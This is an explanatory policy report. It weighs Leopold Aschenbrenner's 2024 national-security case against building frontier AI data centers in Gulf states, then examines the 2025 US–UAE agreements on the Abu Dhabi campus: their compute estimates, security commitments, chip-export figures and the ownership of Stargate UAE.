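# Should Frontier AI Data Centers Be Built in the Gulf? The 2024 National-Security Argument and the 2025 US–UAE Agreements

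## Background: AI data centers and what the Gulf states offer

On 15 May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centers in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. Eleven months earlier, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such data centers should be built in the United States or close democratic allies, and that building them in Gulf autocracies would endanger American security.

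### Training, inference and model weights

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT is stored as a file of numbers called the model weights. Training sets these numbers. Specialized chips, most of them made by Nvidia, process enormous amounts of text, images and computer code, compare the model's predictions with the actual data, and adjust the weights slightly each time. This can take months for a leading model. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without paying for the training, which is why Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes the weights as a model's core intellectual property.

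Training on this scale works best when the chips operate as one machine. Builders therefore form a cluster by putting tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in one data center, or in several close together, and connecting them with very fast links. Engineers may learn to spread a single training run over many distant sites, which Aschenbrenner flagged as a key uncertainty because a hundred modest power supplies are much easier to find than one huge one.

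Inference is the use of the finished model, after training, to answer questions or write code for users. A single request needs only a few chips, so companies can spread inference across many sites and put some of them near their customers. Inference already takes most of the hardware at some firms. Meta had bought 350,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's leading model at the time) by early 2024. By Aschenbrenner's account, only about 45,000 of them were in its largest training clusters, and nearly all the rest were used for inference. In the UAE, three data centers under construction for Microsoft were all meant for inference, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report by scholars who toured the country for the Washington think tank in late 2024.

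Data centers built for inference also pose security risks. A data center must hold a copy of a model's weights to run it, so an inference site may hold a company's most valuable file from the day it opens. Much the same chips can handle both inference and training, so the owner of a large enough site could later use it for training.

### Why gigawatts

Compute is the capacity to run AI calculations. People measure it in chips, in operations per second, or in the electric power the chips draw, and power has become the usual unit for large clusters. Chip counts become outdated because each generation of chips does several times the work of the one before. Builders also run short of power. Aschenbrenner wrote that in 2024 a buyer might wait a year for chips, while power, land and permits took much longer.

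A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. *UAE chip deal* (Combs), published the day after the Abu Dhabi announcement, quotes an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that 5 GW would support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is 2 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which has to cover the server, network and cooling as well as the chip itself. At that rate, 1 GW would support about 500,000 chips, and 200 MW about 100,000.

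Other figures mostly agree with the 2 kW rule. CSIS equates a 100 MW data center with 50,000 to 60,000 of the older H100s, a little under 2 kW each. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus has a planned capacity of 200 MW, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and will probably hold 100,000 chips, according to The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The exception is Just Security's estimate that 35,000 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips fill 100 MW, or nearly 3 kW each. At that rate, a gigawatt holds only 350,000. The 2 kW rule is good enough for comparing sites, but it may overstate how many of the newest and most power-hungry chips will fit.

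Fewer chips can provide as much compute if each is more powerful, so analysts often convert chip counts into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s that would do the same work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi will equal 253,000 H100s, or about two and a half for each of the 100,000 chips. It projects about 2 million for the full first gigawatt, which it expects in early 2028.

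A gigawatt of data center capacity also costs tens of billions of dollars. *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander 2026) gives a going rate of $10–20 billion "or more", while Epoch AI puts the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at $37.9 billion. The lower range probably excludes some chip costs.

The world's total AI compute is uncertain. Alexander cites a McKinsey estimate of 44 GW of AI data centers in early 2025 and a Brookfield estimate of 15 GW a few months later, and suspects that the two firms define "AI" differently. The AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had about 15 GW at the start of 2026, or three-quarters of the world's total. A compute share is the fraction of a stated total that is in one place or under one owner. A finished 5 GW campus would equal a third of the project's estimate for the United States in early 2026, but only a tenth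 of the 50 GW it expects the country to have by 2028.

### What the Gulf states bring

The first thing the Gulf states offer is cheap electricity. They burn their own gas, which they have traditionally sold to power producers well below market prices, and they build solar and wind plants at record-low cost. Alexander reports a Saudi solar contract from October 2025 at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The UAE's 5.6 GW Barakah nuclear plant cost less than a third as much per megawatt as the newest American reactor. Abu Dhabi is also building a 5.2 GW solar plant with a giant battery. Its planners originally wanted to use the plant to make hydrogen for export, but they now intend most of its output for data centers.

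The Gulf states have plenty of land, and their governments welcome data centers. State companies control most electricity generation and distribution, so a large customer can sign one long contract and know its price. Local residents rarely object, partly because the state subsidizes household electricity and partly because political protest is uncommon. In the United States, local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centers.

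The Gulf's climate offsets some of this advantage. Cooling is harder in the heat and fresh water is scarce, so the ratio of the total power a data center draws to the power that reaches its computers, a standard measure of waste, averages about 1.8 in the Gulf, against 1.54 worldwide. However, most of the region's existing data centers do ordinary cloud work, and newer cooling methods should narrow the gap. Alexander thinks cheap power arguably outweighs the disadvantage.

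The Gulf states also offer capital. Their sovereign wealth funds, which invest surplus oil and gas income, manage over $5 trillion. Even American companies that had been reluctant to take Gulf money changed their position. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had objected on ethical grounds to working on AI with non-democratic countries, but in 2025 he told staff that without Middle Eastern money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". However, Gulf funds can invest in AI without the data centers being in the Gulf. They already own shares in American AI companies and pay for data centers in the United States. The case for building in the Gulf therefore has to rest on power, land and speed.

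Speed has the best reputation of the three but the weakest evidence. Rulers who answer to few people can decide quickly, and Alexander counts this as the region's defining strength, while conceding that it also leads to wasted capital and sudden reversals. Yet according to a model cited by Just Security, connecting a 100 MW data center in the UAE took about 22 months before the 2026 war with Iran, only about two months less than in the United States. Epoch AI notes that a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman was running more than a year late. The stronger claim is that the Gulf can add gigawatts at a single site, which an American utility would struggle to do. Executives at Microsoft and other large cloud companies evidently believed some version of this, since they told CSIS that nearly all of them would find the UAE at least as attractive as the United States if Washington approved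 chip exports quickly.

### What they want in return

The Gulf's rulers want income that will outlast oil. Alexander adds that AI suits their economies unusually well because it could replace some of the low-skilled foreign labor they depend on. The UAE's strategists told CSIS that they aim to draw 20 percent of the country's non-oil output from AI by 2031.

Gulf governments also hope that selling compute will give them international influence, as selling oil does now, according to Soliman's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* (2026). An Emirati writing in the Washington Examiner (*America holds the chips*) called the plan the most ambitious bet the UAE has ever made, "and the one most likely to fail".

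The Gulf states also want the technology itself. Gulf funds had invested in Silicon Valley for two decades, but *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Phenomenal World, 2026) points out that owning shares brought little know-how home. Hosting clusters might bring more. The best chips and most of the best models are American, so to host the best clusters, the Gulf states have to deal with Washington, which decides where the chips may go.

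The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, and voters cannot remove its rulers. Abu Dhabi, the capital, holds most of the oil wealth. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the federation's president. His brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, is national security adviser and the central figure in Emirati AI.

Tahnoun founded G42 in 2018 and still chairs it. Abu Dhabi runs most of its AI ventures through the company. Reporters usually call G42 state-backed, while a 2024 CNN article, reprinted by Egypt Independent, names Tahnoun as the controlling shareholder. The two descriptions are hard to separate in a state run by one family. G42 builds the Abu Dhabi campus, and its subsidiary Core42 sells cloud services. G42 had close ties to Chinese technology firms but cut them, at least formally, under American pressure. According to Just Security, Emirati officials had reportedly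 promised by July 2026 that American investors would come to own most of the company.

G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, set up the investment firm MGX in 2024 with a target of $100 billion in assets. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tahnoun, the official in charge of the country's national security, heads both G42 and MGX, so an American company that rents chips from G42 and raises money from MGX is dealing with him in both cases.

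### The forecast behind the 2024 argument

Aschenbrenner wrote for readers who he thought had not grasped how fast AI was moving. His central forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He reached this date by extending trends. The compute used for the largest models had grown about threefold a year, and better algorithms had added roughly as much again. He also counted gains from "unhobbling," which meant giving models tools and turning chatbots into agents that carry out long tasks. Four years of such growth had led from GPT-2, which could barely count to five, to GPT-4, which did well in school-leaving exams. Four more years might produce a model that could do the work of an AI researcher.

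Threefold a year is about tenfold every two years. Applied to the largest training clusters, and with rough figures throughout, that gives the essay's best-known numbers:

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | $500 million | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | billions | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | tens of billions | a large nuclear reactor |
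| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | hundreds of billions | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | over $1 trillion | more than 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner thought that AGI would probably need a cluster costing no more than about $100 billion, which roughly matches the 2028 row. The 100 GW cluster was for superintelligence, which might follow, or for AGI if it proved harder than expected.

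The forecast's spending figures have held up well. In mid-2024, stock analysts expected Nvidia to take in perhaps $130 billion in 2025, while the essay's forecast was over $200 billion. Alexander reports that Nvidia's chip sales passed $200 billion that year. The essay's estimate for worldwide AI investment in 2026 was $500 billion. Early that year, four American companies alone planned $650 billion of capital spending, most of it on data centers. If anything, the table's hardware figure is too low. It is 1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, half of what Epoch AI now projects for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. In Alexander's judgment, AI agents had begun to match human programmers by early 2026.

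Such a forecast makes the location of a data center a security question as well as a commercial one. If AI is just another useful kind of software, a cluster in Abu Dhabi is like an aluminum smelter there. Its owners choose the site for cheap power and lose money if relations sour. If the forecast is right, a few buildings will hold both the weights of a system that could decide the balance of power between states and the chips needed to run it, and the host government can send in police or cut the electricity. A 10 GW cluster for 2028 needs land and power years ahead, so companies would be choosing sites for AGI while most people still thought the sites were for chatbots. The choice of site matters even if AGI arrives in 2032 instead of 2027, because a campus with its own power supply will outlast several generations of chips, and AGI may well run in buildings whose sites companies chose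 in 2025.

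## The 2024 argument for building at home

Aschenbrenner made his case against Gulf data centers in a few pages of *Situational Awareness*, which Fortune (2025) describes as a 165-page monograph. Most of the work concerns the pace of AI progress, security at AI companies and the rivalry with China. The passage on where to build, headed "The Clusters of Democracy", takes up little more than a page. It names no Gulf state but links to a November 2023 New York Times article about G42.

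He was blunter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that came out on the same day. Patel asked him why the clusters had to be in the United States, and he replied, "Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?" Most of what he says about location depends on that comparison with the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

Aschenbrenner had recently left OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He says OpenAI dismissed him that spring after he shared a memo about security with its board, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a scorecard of the essay's forecasts. He then founded an AI investment firm, which was a $1.5 billion hedge fund by the time Fortune profiled him in October 2025. The firm gives him a financial interest in the forecast that AI will keep growing, but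 no obvious financial interest in where the clusters are built.

### The six steps

Together, the essay and the interview give this argument:

1. The clusters that companies are planning now may be the ones that train and run AGI.
2. A host government has physical access to the data center, so it can steal the model weights and perhaps pass them to China.
3. It can also seize the chips, and build or run AGI itself.
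4. Even a host that does neither gains leverage, because everyone knows that it could.
5. Nobody can undo the harm afterward.
6. The United States can build the clusters itself.

The clusters therefore belong in the United States or in close democratic allies.

On the first step, Aschenbrenner claimed only that the planned clusters "may well" be the ones for AGI. He told Patel that true AGI would most likely need a cluster of around 10 GW, which he expected in 2028. The Abu Dhabi campus will have half that power, but if all of it provides as much computing capacity per gigawatt as Epoch AI projects for the first gigawatt, it would match the essay's 2028 cluster. The site is clearly of the size he had in mind, though a single developer would need all of it to match that cluster.

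Companies could answer that a Gulf site will only do inference. When Patel raised this, Aschenbrenner said it is hard to tell inference from training. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and most of that work is running the model. Owners might also link separate sites later.

Theft, seizure or leverage would each be enough to justify building at home if the risk is serious, so a defender of Gulf sites has to answer all three. The leverage in Aschenbrenner's account comes from threats of theft and seizure that the host never has to state. Safeguards that ruled out both would therefore remove most of that leverage, though the host could still cut the electricity.

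The word "irreversible" applies differently to stolen files and seized chips. The theft of a file is permanent because the owner cannot recall the copies. A government can hand back a data center, so the harm from a seizure is permanent only if the host does something decisive in the meantime, which is plausible if AI is improving as fast as Aschenbrenner expected. A company that regrets building gigawatts of capacity in Abu Dhabi would also remain exposed to these risks for the years it takes to replace that capacity elsewhere.

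The argument depends on the claim that America can build the data centers at home. The other steps show only that Gulf sites are dangerous, and an American might well accept that danger if the only alternative were AGI in China. Aschenbrenner therefore argued that the United States has ample natural gas and that the obstacles are "entirely self-made", by which he meant permits, utility rules and companies' climate commitments. He told Patel that money was no obstacle either, because Microsoft could sell hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds.

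He also thought some of his colleagues in technology had privately lost faith in their own system and believed that only autocracies could mobilize industry on this scale. He reminded Patel that as late as 1961 the economist Paul Samuelson had predicted that the Soviet Union would outgrow the United States.

Aschenbrenner's argument about theft assumes, without stating it, that a cluster at home would be safer from thieves. Yet he thought American security was terrible. He described how a Google employee allegedly stole AI code by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as PDF files. He also noted that Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any AI lab, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. If Chinese spies can take the weights from San Francisco, moving a cluster from Abu Dhabi to Texas does little to stop them. The argument about theft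 therefore holds only if the labs are also secured, which he proposed to do through a crash program. His arguments about seizure and leverage don't depend on that program.

### Forecasts, claims about states and values

The steps need different kinds of evidence, and a late arrival of AGI would weaken some more than others. The last column covers the case where AGI arrives in the 2040s.

| Step | Kind of claim | If AGI comes in the 2040s |
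|---|---|---|
| Planned clusters may run AGI | Forecast about technology | False for today's chips, perhaps true for the sites |
| The host can steal the weights | Technical claim, plus a judgment of the rulers | Still true, but the models are worth less |
| The host can seize the chips | Claim about how states act in a crisis | Still true, with less to gain |
| The host gains leverage | Claim about bargaining | Weaker |
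| Nobody can undo the harm | Technical fact for weights, doubtful for chips | Newer models overtake the stolen ones |
| America can build for itself | Forecast about engineering and politics | Stronger, with more time to build |
| Clusters belong at home or with allies | Value judgment | Less urgent |

The claims about states are the least supported part of the two texts. A host government could easily be shown to have the means to steal a model or seize a data center, but Aschenbrenner offered little evidence that the Emirati government would do so beyond adjectives such as "capricious", a comparison with American dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s, and a remark to Patel about "weird ties to China". He may have thought that further evidence was unnecessary because even a small chance of theft is too much if a stolen model could decide the balance of power. But that reasoning makes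 the case against Gulf sites depend even more on the forecast.

The conclusion also depends on two value judgments that no forecast can settle. One is that national security should take priority over climate commitments and cheap capital. The other is that an American lead is good for the world, or at least better than the alternatives.

A delay of a few years would change little, since the campus will outlast its first chips, but a delay of fifteen years would change a lot. Aschenbrenner's reasoning suggests that if the delay isn't short, it will probably be long. He attributed the rapid growth in compute to one-time gains. Companies were moving from million-dollar training runs to clusters costing $100 billion or more, close to the most that anyone could afford, and chip designers were specializing their products for AI, which they can do only once. If all this didn't produce AGI within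 five to ten years, he wrote, it "might be a long way out".

In that case, Abu Dhabi would replace its chips several times before AGI arrived, and each new generation would need Washington's approval, giving the US repeated chances to reconsider. In the meantime, the host could steal only lesser models. Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, arguing that the weights would be highly useful for research and for training other models, and a huge economic boon if the thieves dared to use them. If Mowshowitz is right, theft is a serious problem whenever AGI arrives. Even so, a flat ban is hard to justify if AGI is far off, and the question becomes which models and how many chips to allow in the Gulf.

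### Uranium and bombs

When Aschenbrenner wrote the essay, Washington was spending heavily to bring chip production home from Asia. He thought this was worthwhile but less important than having the data centers at home. He compared having a chip factory abroad to having a uranium deposit abroad, and having an AGI data center abroad to having "the literal nukes be built and stored abroad".

The analogy holds in the respect that matters most to him, because the data center contains the finished product. A government that seizes a uranium mine still has to enrich the ore and design a weapon, and one that seizes a chip factory still has to assemble a cluster and train a model. A government that seizes a data center with AGI weights inside can use the system the same day, provided it can get past the encryption and keep the machines running.

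However, foreign chip factories pose more risk than the comparison to uranium deposits implies. Later in the essay, Aschenbrenner worried that China might invade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, around the time AGI arrives. He asked readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960. Relying on a foreign source is tolerable when there are others, so he was relaxed about factories in Japan and South Korea but not about Taiwan.

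The analogy also fails in several ways, first because chips become obsolete much faster than bombs. Aschenbrenner assumed that the computation a dollar buys would grow by about 35 percent a year, so after five years new chips would offer about four and a half times as much for the money. The largest clusters grow faster still, so a host that seized the world's largest would, two years later, have only a tenth of the compute of the new largest one. Obsolescence offers little protection against a seizure if events move quickly. Aschenbrenner expected AGI to automate AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year, and during that year a slightly old cluster would still be very useful.

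A data center also needs a continuing supply of networking parts, software updates and replacements for broken chips, all from companies that are subject to US law. A stored bomb needs maintenance too, but its holder doesn't have to keep ordering parts from the country it took the bomb from.

A bigger difference is that a data center can be operated remotely. An American company can run a cluster in Abu Dhabi from an office in Virginia, choose which models to send there, and delete them. The people with the passwords have most of the control until the host takes the site by force. If the owner never sends AGI weights to the site, it holds nothing comparable to a bomb.

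In Patel's interview, Aschenbrenner gave a better version of the analogy, comparing data centers meant for inference to uranium refinement facilities. Refined uranium can fuel a power station or, after more processing, a bomb, and outsiders have to watch closely to know which the operator intends. A large cluster without AGI weights poses much the same problem. But governments often allow uranium enrichment abroad if inspectors can visit, so this version supports strict conditions more than a ban.

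Even the original version of the analogy doesn't quite rule out foreign sites. The United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, Italy and Turkey during the Cold War with American troops guarding them, so it evidently thought they could be safe abroad in its custody. Taken literally, the analogy also implies that Microsoft shouldn't run AGI even in Texas, because, as Aschenbrenner noted, private companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. He more or less accepted this, since he expected the government to take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, though in partnership with companies rather than through outright nationalization.

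Dubach makes a more basic objection to the comparison with the Manhattan Project. States could control nuclear weapons because bombs need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are scarce and hard to make. Model weights are data, so a thief with one copy can make any number of them, and researchers elsewhere can learn the underlying methods from published papers. This makes theft worse than the analogy suggests, since stealing a bomb yields only one bomb. It also makes location matter less, because the first leak could happen anywhere.

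### Objections to the national framing

*The AI guys meet national security*, a newsletter post published the week after the essay, rejected the argument at a more basic level. It argued that it was strange to predict an unrecognizable world and then worry about China. It doubted that a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, would care about nationalities or that anyone could make it serve a particular country. If that doubt is right, a cluster in Texas is as dangerous as one in Abu Dhabi.

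Aschenbrenner had a partial answer. He agreed that controlling such systems was an unsolved problem but was optimistic about solving it. He argued that a country can slow down to work on safety if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months. By that reasoning, theft from a Gulf site would endanger everyone because it would take away that time. The argument holds only if the leading country uses its lead to work on safety. Mowshowitz doubted that extra time at the end would be enough, and he saw little evidence that China would be more reckless than the United States.

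The newsletter post *The AI guys meet national security* also accuses Aschenbrenner of asking Americans to sacrifice climate policy and much of their ordinary politics on the word of people who would become fantastically rich. It predicts that anyone who objects will be called a traitor. The post unfairly says that he offered nothing on renewable energy, when he proposed solar power, batteries, geothermal energy and small nuclear reactors as an alternative to gas. But either option involves sweeping aside environmental reviews and utility regulation. He treated these mainly as obstacles and said little about why voters might want them.

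Mowshowitz thought the climate objection was confused, because carbon does the same damage wherever it is emitted. He was right, and a company doesn't help the climate by moving its emissions abroad. He also suggested that American gas would be cleaner than Gulf power, which he presumed came from oil, but this is doubtful because the UAE has gas, nuclear and solar plants.

The argument also appeals to the American "national interest", which gives a reader in Seoul or Berlin no reason to agree. But Aschenbrenner had a broader reason too. He wrote that he believes in democracy because he does not know which values are right, and free societies can correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could have perfectly obedient robot police and nearly perfect lie detection, so his mistakes would never be corrected. Aschenbrenner told Patel that growing up in Germany had made such dangers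 feel real. His great-grandmother lived under the Nazis and then, for most of her life, under the East German dictatorship.

This reason applies to any democracy, so it would favor a cluster in Canada or Norway as much as one in Pennsylvania. Yet in the passage on location he mentions allied countries only in a parenthesis, and he almost always presents the choice as one between America and the Gulf. He spent most of his effort arguing for American sites, although the case for democratic sites in general is stronger.

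### Why allies are different

Aschenbrenner's argument must be mainly about regimes, because he makes an exception for allies. Japanese police could enter a data center as easily as Emirati police, and technicians in Tokyo would have the same physical access to the servers. If theft and seizure were simply risks of building abroad, he would have had to rule out every foreign site.

He objected to Gulf regimes because of their lack of accountability, their connection with China, and what any autocrat might do with AGI. He told Patel that the Gulf has no equivalent of Microsoft's board, "only the dictator". These objections are separate. A monarchy can cut its ties to Chinese companies and remain a monarchy, and elected governments can also quarrel with Washington. An agreement can address the Chinese connection and perhaps access to the servers, but it cannot turn the UAE into a democracy,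 so a strict reading of "close democratic allies" would still exclude it.

The essay is vague about who qualifies. For joint work on superintelligence, Aschenbrenner suggested Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO, and other "core" democratic allies. His model was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other. He gave no rule for doubtful cases such as Turkey, which is in NATO, or India, which is a democracy but not a treaty ally. A coalition could have settled such questions, but Dubach found that none had formed by May 2026. Instead, the American government had approved the Gulf projects. Aschenbrenner was wrong about what Washington would do, but that doesn't refute his advice, which Washington didn't take.

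Mowshowitz agreed with Aschenbrenner about where to build. He saw OpenAI head Sam Altman's plans to build in the UAE as evidence that Altman "is not our friend". But he found it "rather jarring" that Aschenbrenner was so optimistic about cooperation with allies while dismissing cooperation with rivals as hopeless. Aschenbrenner thought any treaty with China would collapse because the reward for cheating was too great. Mowshowitz replied that data centers are large buildings, so each side might be able to monitor the other, and that it would be crazy not to try.

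If AGI would let its owner dominate the world, a British or Japanese government hosting the data centers would also be tempted to keep a copy of it. Alliances guarantee less as the stakes rise. Aschenbrenner could answer that courts, elections and a free press make such a betrayal harder to plan and easier to expose. This seems partly right, and it makes allied sites safer than Gulf ones, but some risk remains.

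Aschenbrenner's essay is also ambiguous about whether American control would make a cluster in the Gulf acceptable. In the pages on location, he insisted that the clusters be in America or allied democracies, but near the end he wrote that America must *control* the core infrastructure. An American company could own a building in Abu Dhabi, staff it and hold all the passwords. If that counts as control, good enough safeguards could satisfy him, unless a government can always override them on its own territory.

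After the May 2025 announcements, Mowshowitz leaned toward the first view in *America makes AI chip diffusion deal with UAE and KSA* (KSA is Saudi Arabia). He still did not consider the Gulf states reliable allies, and even the best version of the agreements would have made him deeply uncomfortable. But he thought trust might be unnecessary if those states were "fully open to whatever it took". He wanted Americans to control and monitor the sites, physically and digitally, at least as strictly as they would at home.

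## What the 2025 US–UAE agreements provide

The United States and the UAE have published only a small part of what they agreed in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* summarizes their framework, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, in four paragraphs. It mentions "a set of joint commitments" but doesn't list them. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version has the same title and wording. The White House announced that the two governments had signed an AI agreement, but neither seems to have released it. The available evidence on whether Americans will control the sites as strictly as Mowshowitz hoped consists of press releases, an ambassador's statements and leaks.

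### The official terms

The American promises in the summary are mild. The United States will "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1 GW data center as part of the planned 5 GW, and will make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the country. The two governments will set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the framework and monitor progress. The summary contains no chip numbers, completion dates or penalties. It also has no terms for withdrawing, though the United States has little need for them because it can refuse export licenses for further chip shipments.

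The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the plan for the site. G42 will build the data centers on 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, starting with 1 GW, and power them with nuclear, solar and gas. Only American "hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon) and "approved cloud service providers" may use the compute directly. The two governments will also work on know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to check who rents their chips.

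The press release is less clear about who will run the campus. According to its main text, G42 will build a campus "operated in partnership with several US companies", but in the same release Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, promised that "American companies will operate the data centers". A partnership could give G42 a large role in daily operations, while Lutnick's statement seems to limit it to being the builder and landlord.

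Officials presented the campus as a regional service, and the department promised fast responses to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. This is a weak reason to build there, at least for chatbots. A signal crosses 3,200 km of optical fiber in about a sixtieth of a second, and a chatbot takes seconds to answer, so most users would hardly notice if the data center were much farther away.

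Serving nearby users is inference, but nothing in the published terms forbids training. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the wider Stargate program as "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world" in the service of AGI. The official terms are therefore consistent with the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument, that the planned clusters may be the ones for AGI. The unpublished commitments may limit what companies can train in Abu Dhabi, or which models they can bring there.

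### Matching data centers in America

The UAE's most specific promise is to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). If the UAE finishes the 5 GW campus, it will have to help fund at least 5 GW in the United States. At Epoch AI's cost estimate for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, 5 GW would cost roughly $190 billion in construction and chips.

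The fact sheet's wording is loose, however, so an Emirati fund that bought a small stake in a 5 GW American site might be able to count the whole site. It also sets no date, so the UAE could finish its own data centers years before the American ones. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* describes a different rule, under which each side matches the other's contributions dollar for dollar. That would produce less capacity in America if building costs more there.

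The White House tied the AI agreement to a broader Emirati pledge from March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The pledge averages about a quarter of the UAE's annual output, which the Associated Press put at roughly $540 billion in an article carried by Fortune (2025). Emirati funds can sell other assets to pay for some of it, but the total is better treated as a goal than as a spending plan.

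Matching funds would make the Abu Dhabi campus an addition to American capacity instead of a replacement for it. But in his 2024 argument, Aschenbrenner saw permits and power as the obstacles, not money, and Emirati investment does nothing about permits. The chip analysts Dylan Patel (of SemiAnalysis), Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) disagreed with him about money. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, they argued that the projects of 2025 and 2026 had become too large for even the biggest cloud companies to pay for alone, and that Gulf funds would accept lower returns and take more risk. They also noted that G42 was already in the American market, with a 10 MW data center in Texas and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York.

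### Security promises

The second Emirati commitment in the White House fact sheet is to "further align their national security regulations with the United States", with strong protections against diversion, the illicit transfer of chips or of access to them. The fact sheet doesn't identify the regulations, but they probably include export controls and foreign investment screening, because American and Emirati officials discussed both at a working group meeting on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). After the meeting, the State Department promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance".

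The Emirati ambassador in Washington gave more detail than either government's announcement. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity rules for approved Emirati organizations that acquire controlled American technology. Outside firms would check compliance, auditors would visit regularly, and both governments would oversee the system. The National (2026) reported that by April 2026 the State Department was calling G42's version "already operational".

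G42 is also testing a monitoring system that would give its American partners a live view of how customers use the American chips in the UAE. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes cryptographic tracking of every workload on a cluster. In a statement quoted there, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the arrangement "a voluntary framework". G42 evidently agreed to this safeguard by choice, so it could presumably drop it unless the department makes it a condition of future licenses.

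According to the Reuters article *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. This term has been widely reported, but the official published statements cover diversion and don't mention China. Such a promise may well exist, but outsiders can't tell how broad it is or whether it applies to the whole country or only to G42.

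### The 500,000 chips

The best-known number in the agreements also comes from the press. On 13 May 2025, two days before the announcement, a Bloomberg article in Fortune (2025) described a deal still under negotiation that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips each year until 2027. Reuters, citing two unnamed people, then reported that G42 would get 20 percent of the chips, or 100,000 a year, and that American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest (Malay Mail, 2025). The arrangement would last until at least 2027 and possibly until 2030.

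The governments' announcements did not confirm any of this. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025) noted the day after the announcement that the White House and State Department had not even indicated which chips the campus would use. Other writers soon dropped the caveats. Patel and colleagues wrote of a "guaranteed import quota", and the Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that the two countries had "announced" Emirati plans to buy 500,000 chips annually. The Service may have had a better source than the public statements, but more likely people had repeated the number until it sounded official. The safest reading is that 500,000 was a term in a draft and may or may not be in the final agreement.

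The number fits the size of the campus, since 500,000 chips need about 1 GW and importing that many each year would fill 5 GW in five years. Bloomberg's sources expected G42 alone to end up with the computing power of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s. If each new chip matches two and a half H100s, G42 would need 400,000 to 600,000 chips, which would take four to six years at 100,000 a year. The larger total therefore makes sense only if the deal runs to about 2030 or if later chips are much faster.

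Actual approvals have been far smaller, at least for G42. The first licenses under the framework went to American operators, not G42. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42. That is about a third of what the draft would have given the company in a single year.

For the 2024 argument, who holds the chips matters at least as much as how many there are. If American companies hold 80 percent of them, the Emirati government can't use most of the country's compute for itself without openly taking chips from Microsoft or Oracle. All the chips would still be in the UAE, however, where its police could seize them.

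### Who owns and controls the campus

On 22 May 2025, a week after the campus announcement, six companies launched its first project, Stargate UAE. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on Mohamed bin Zayed's official website, describes their roles. G42 builds the 1 GW cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies GB300 systems, and Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is also a partner, but its role is not stated.

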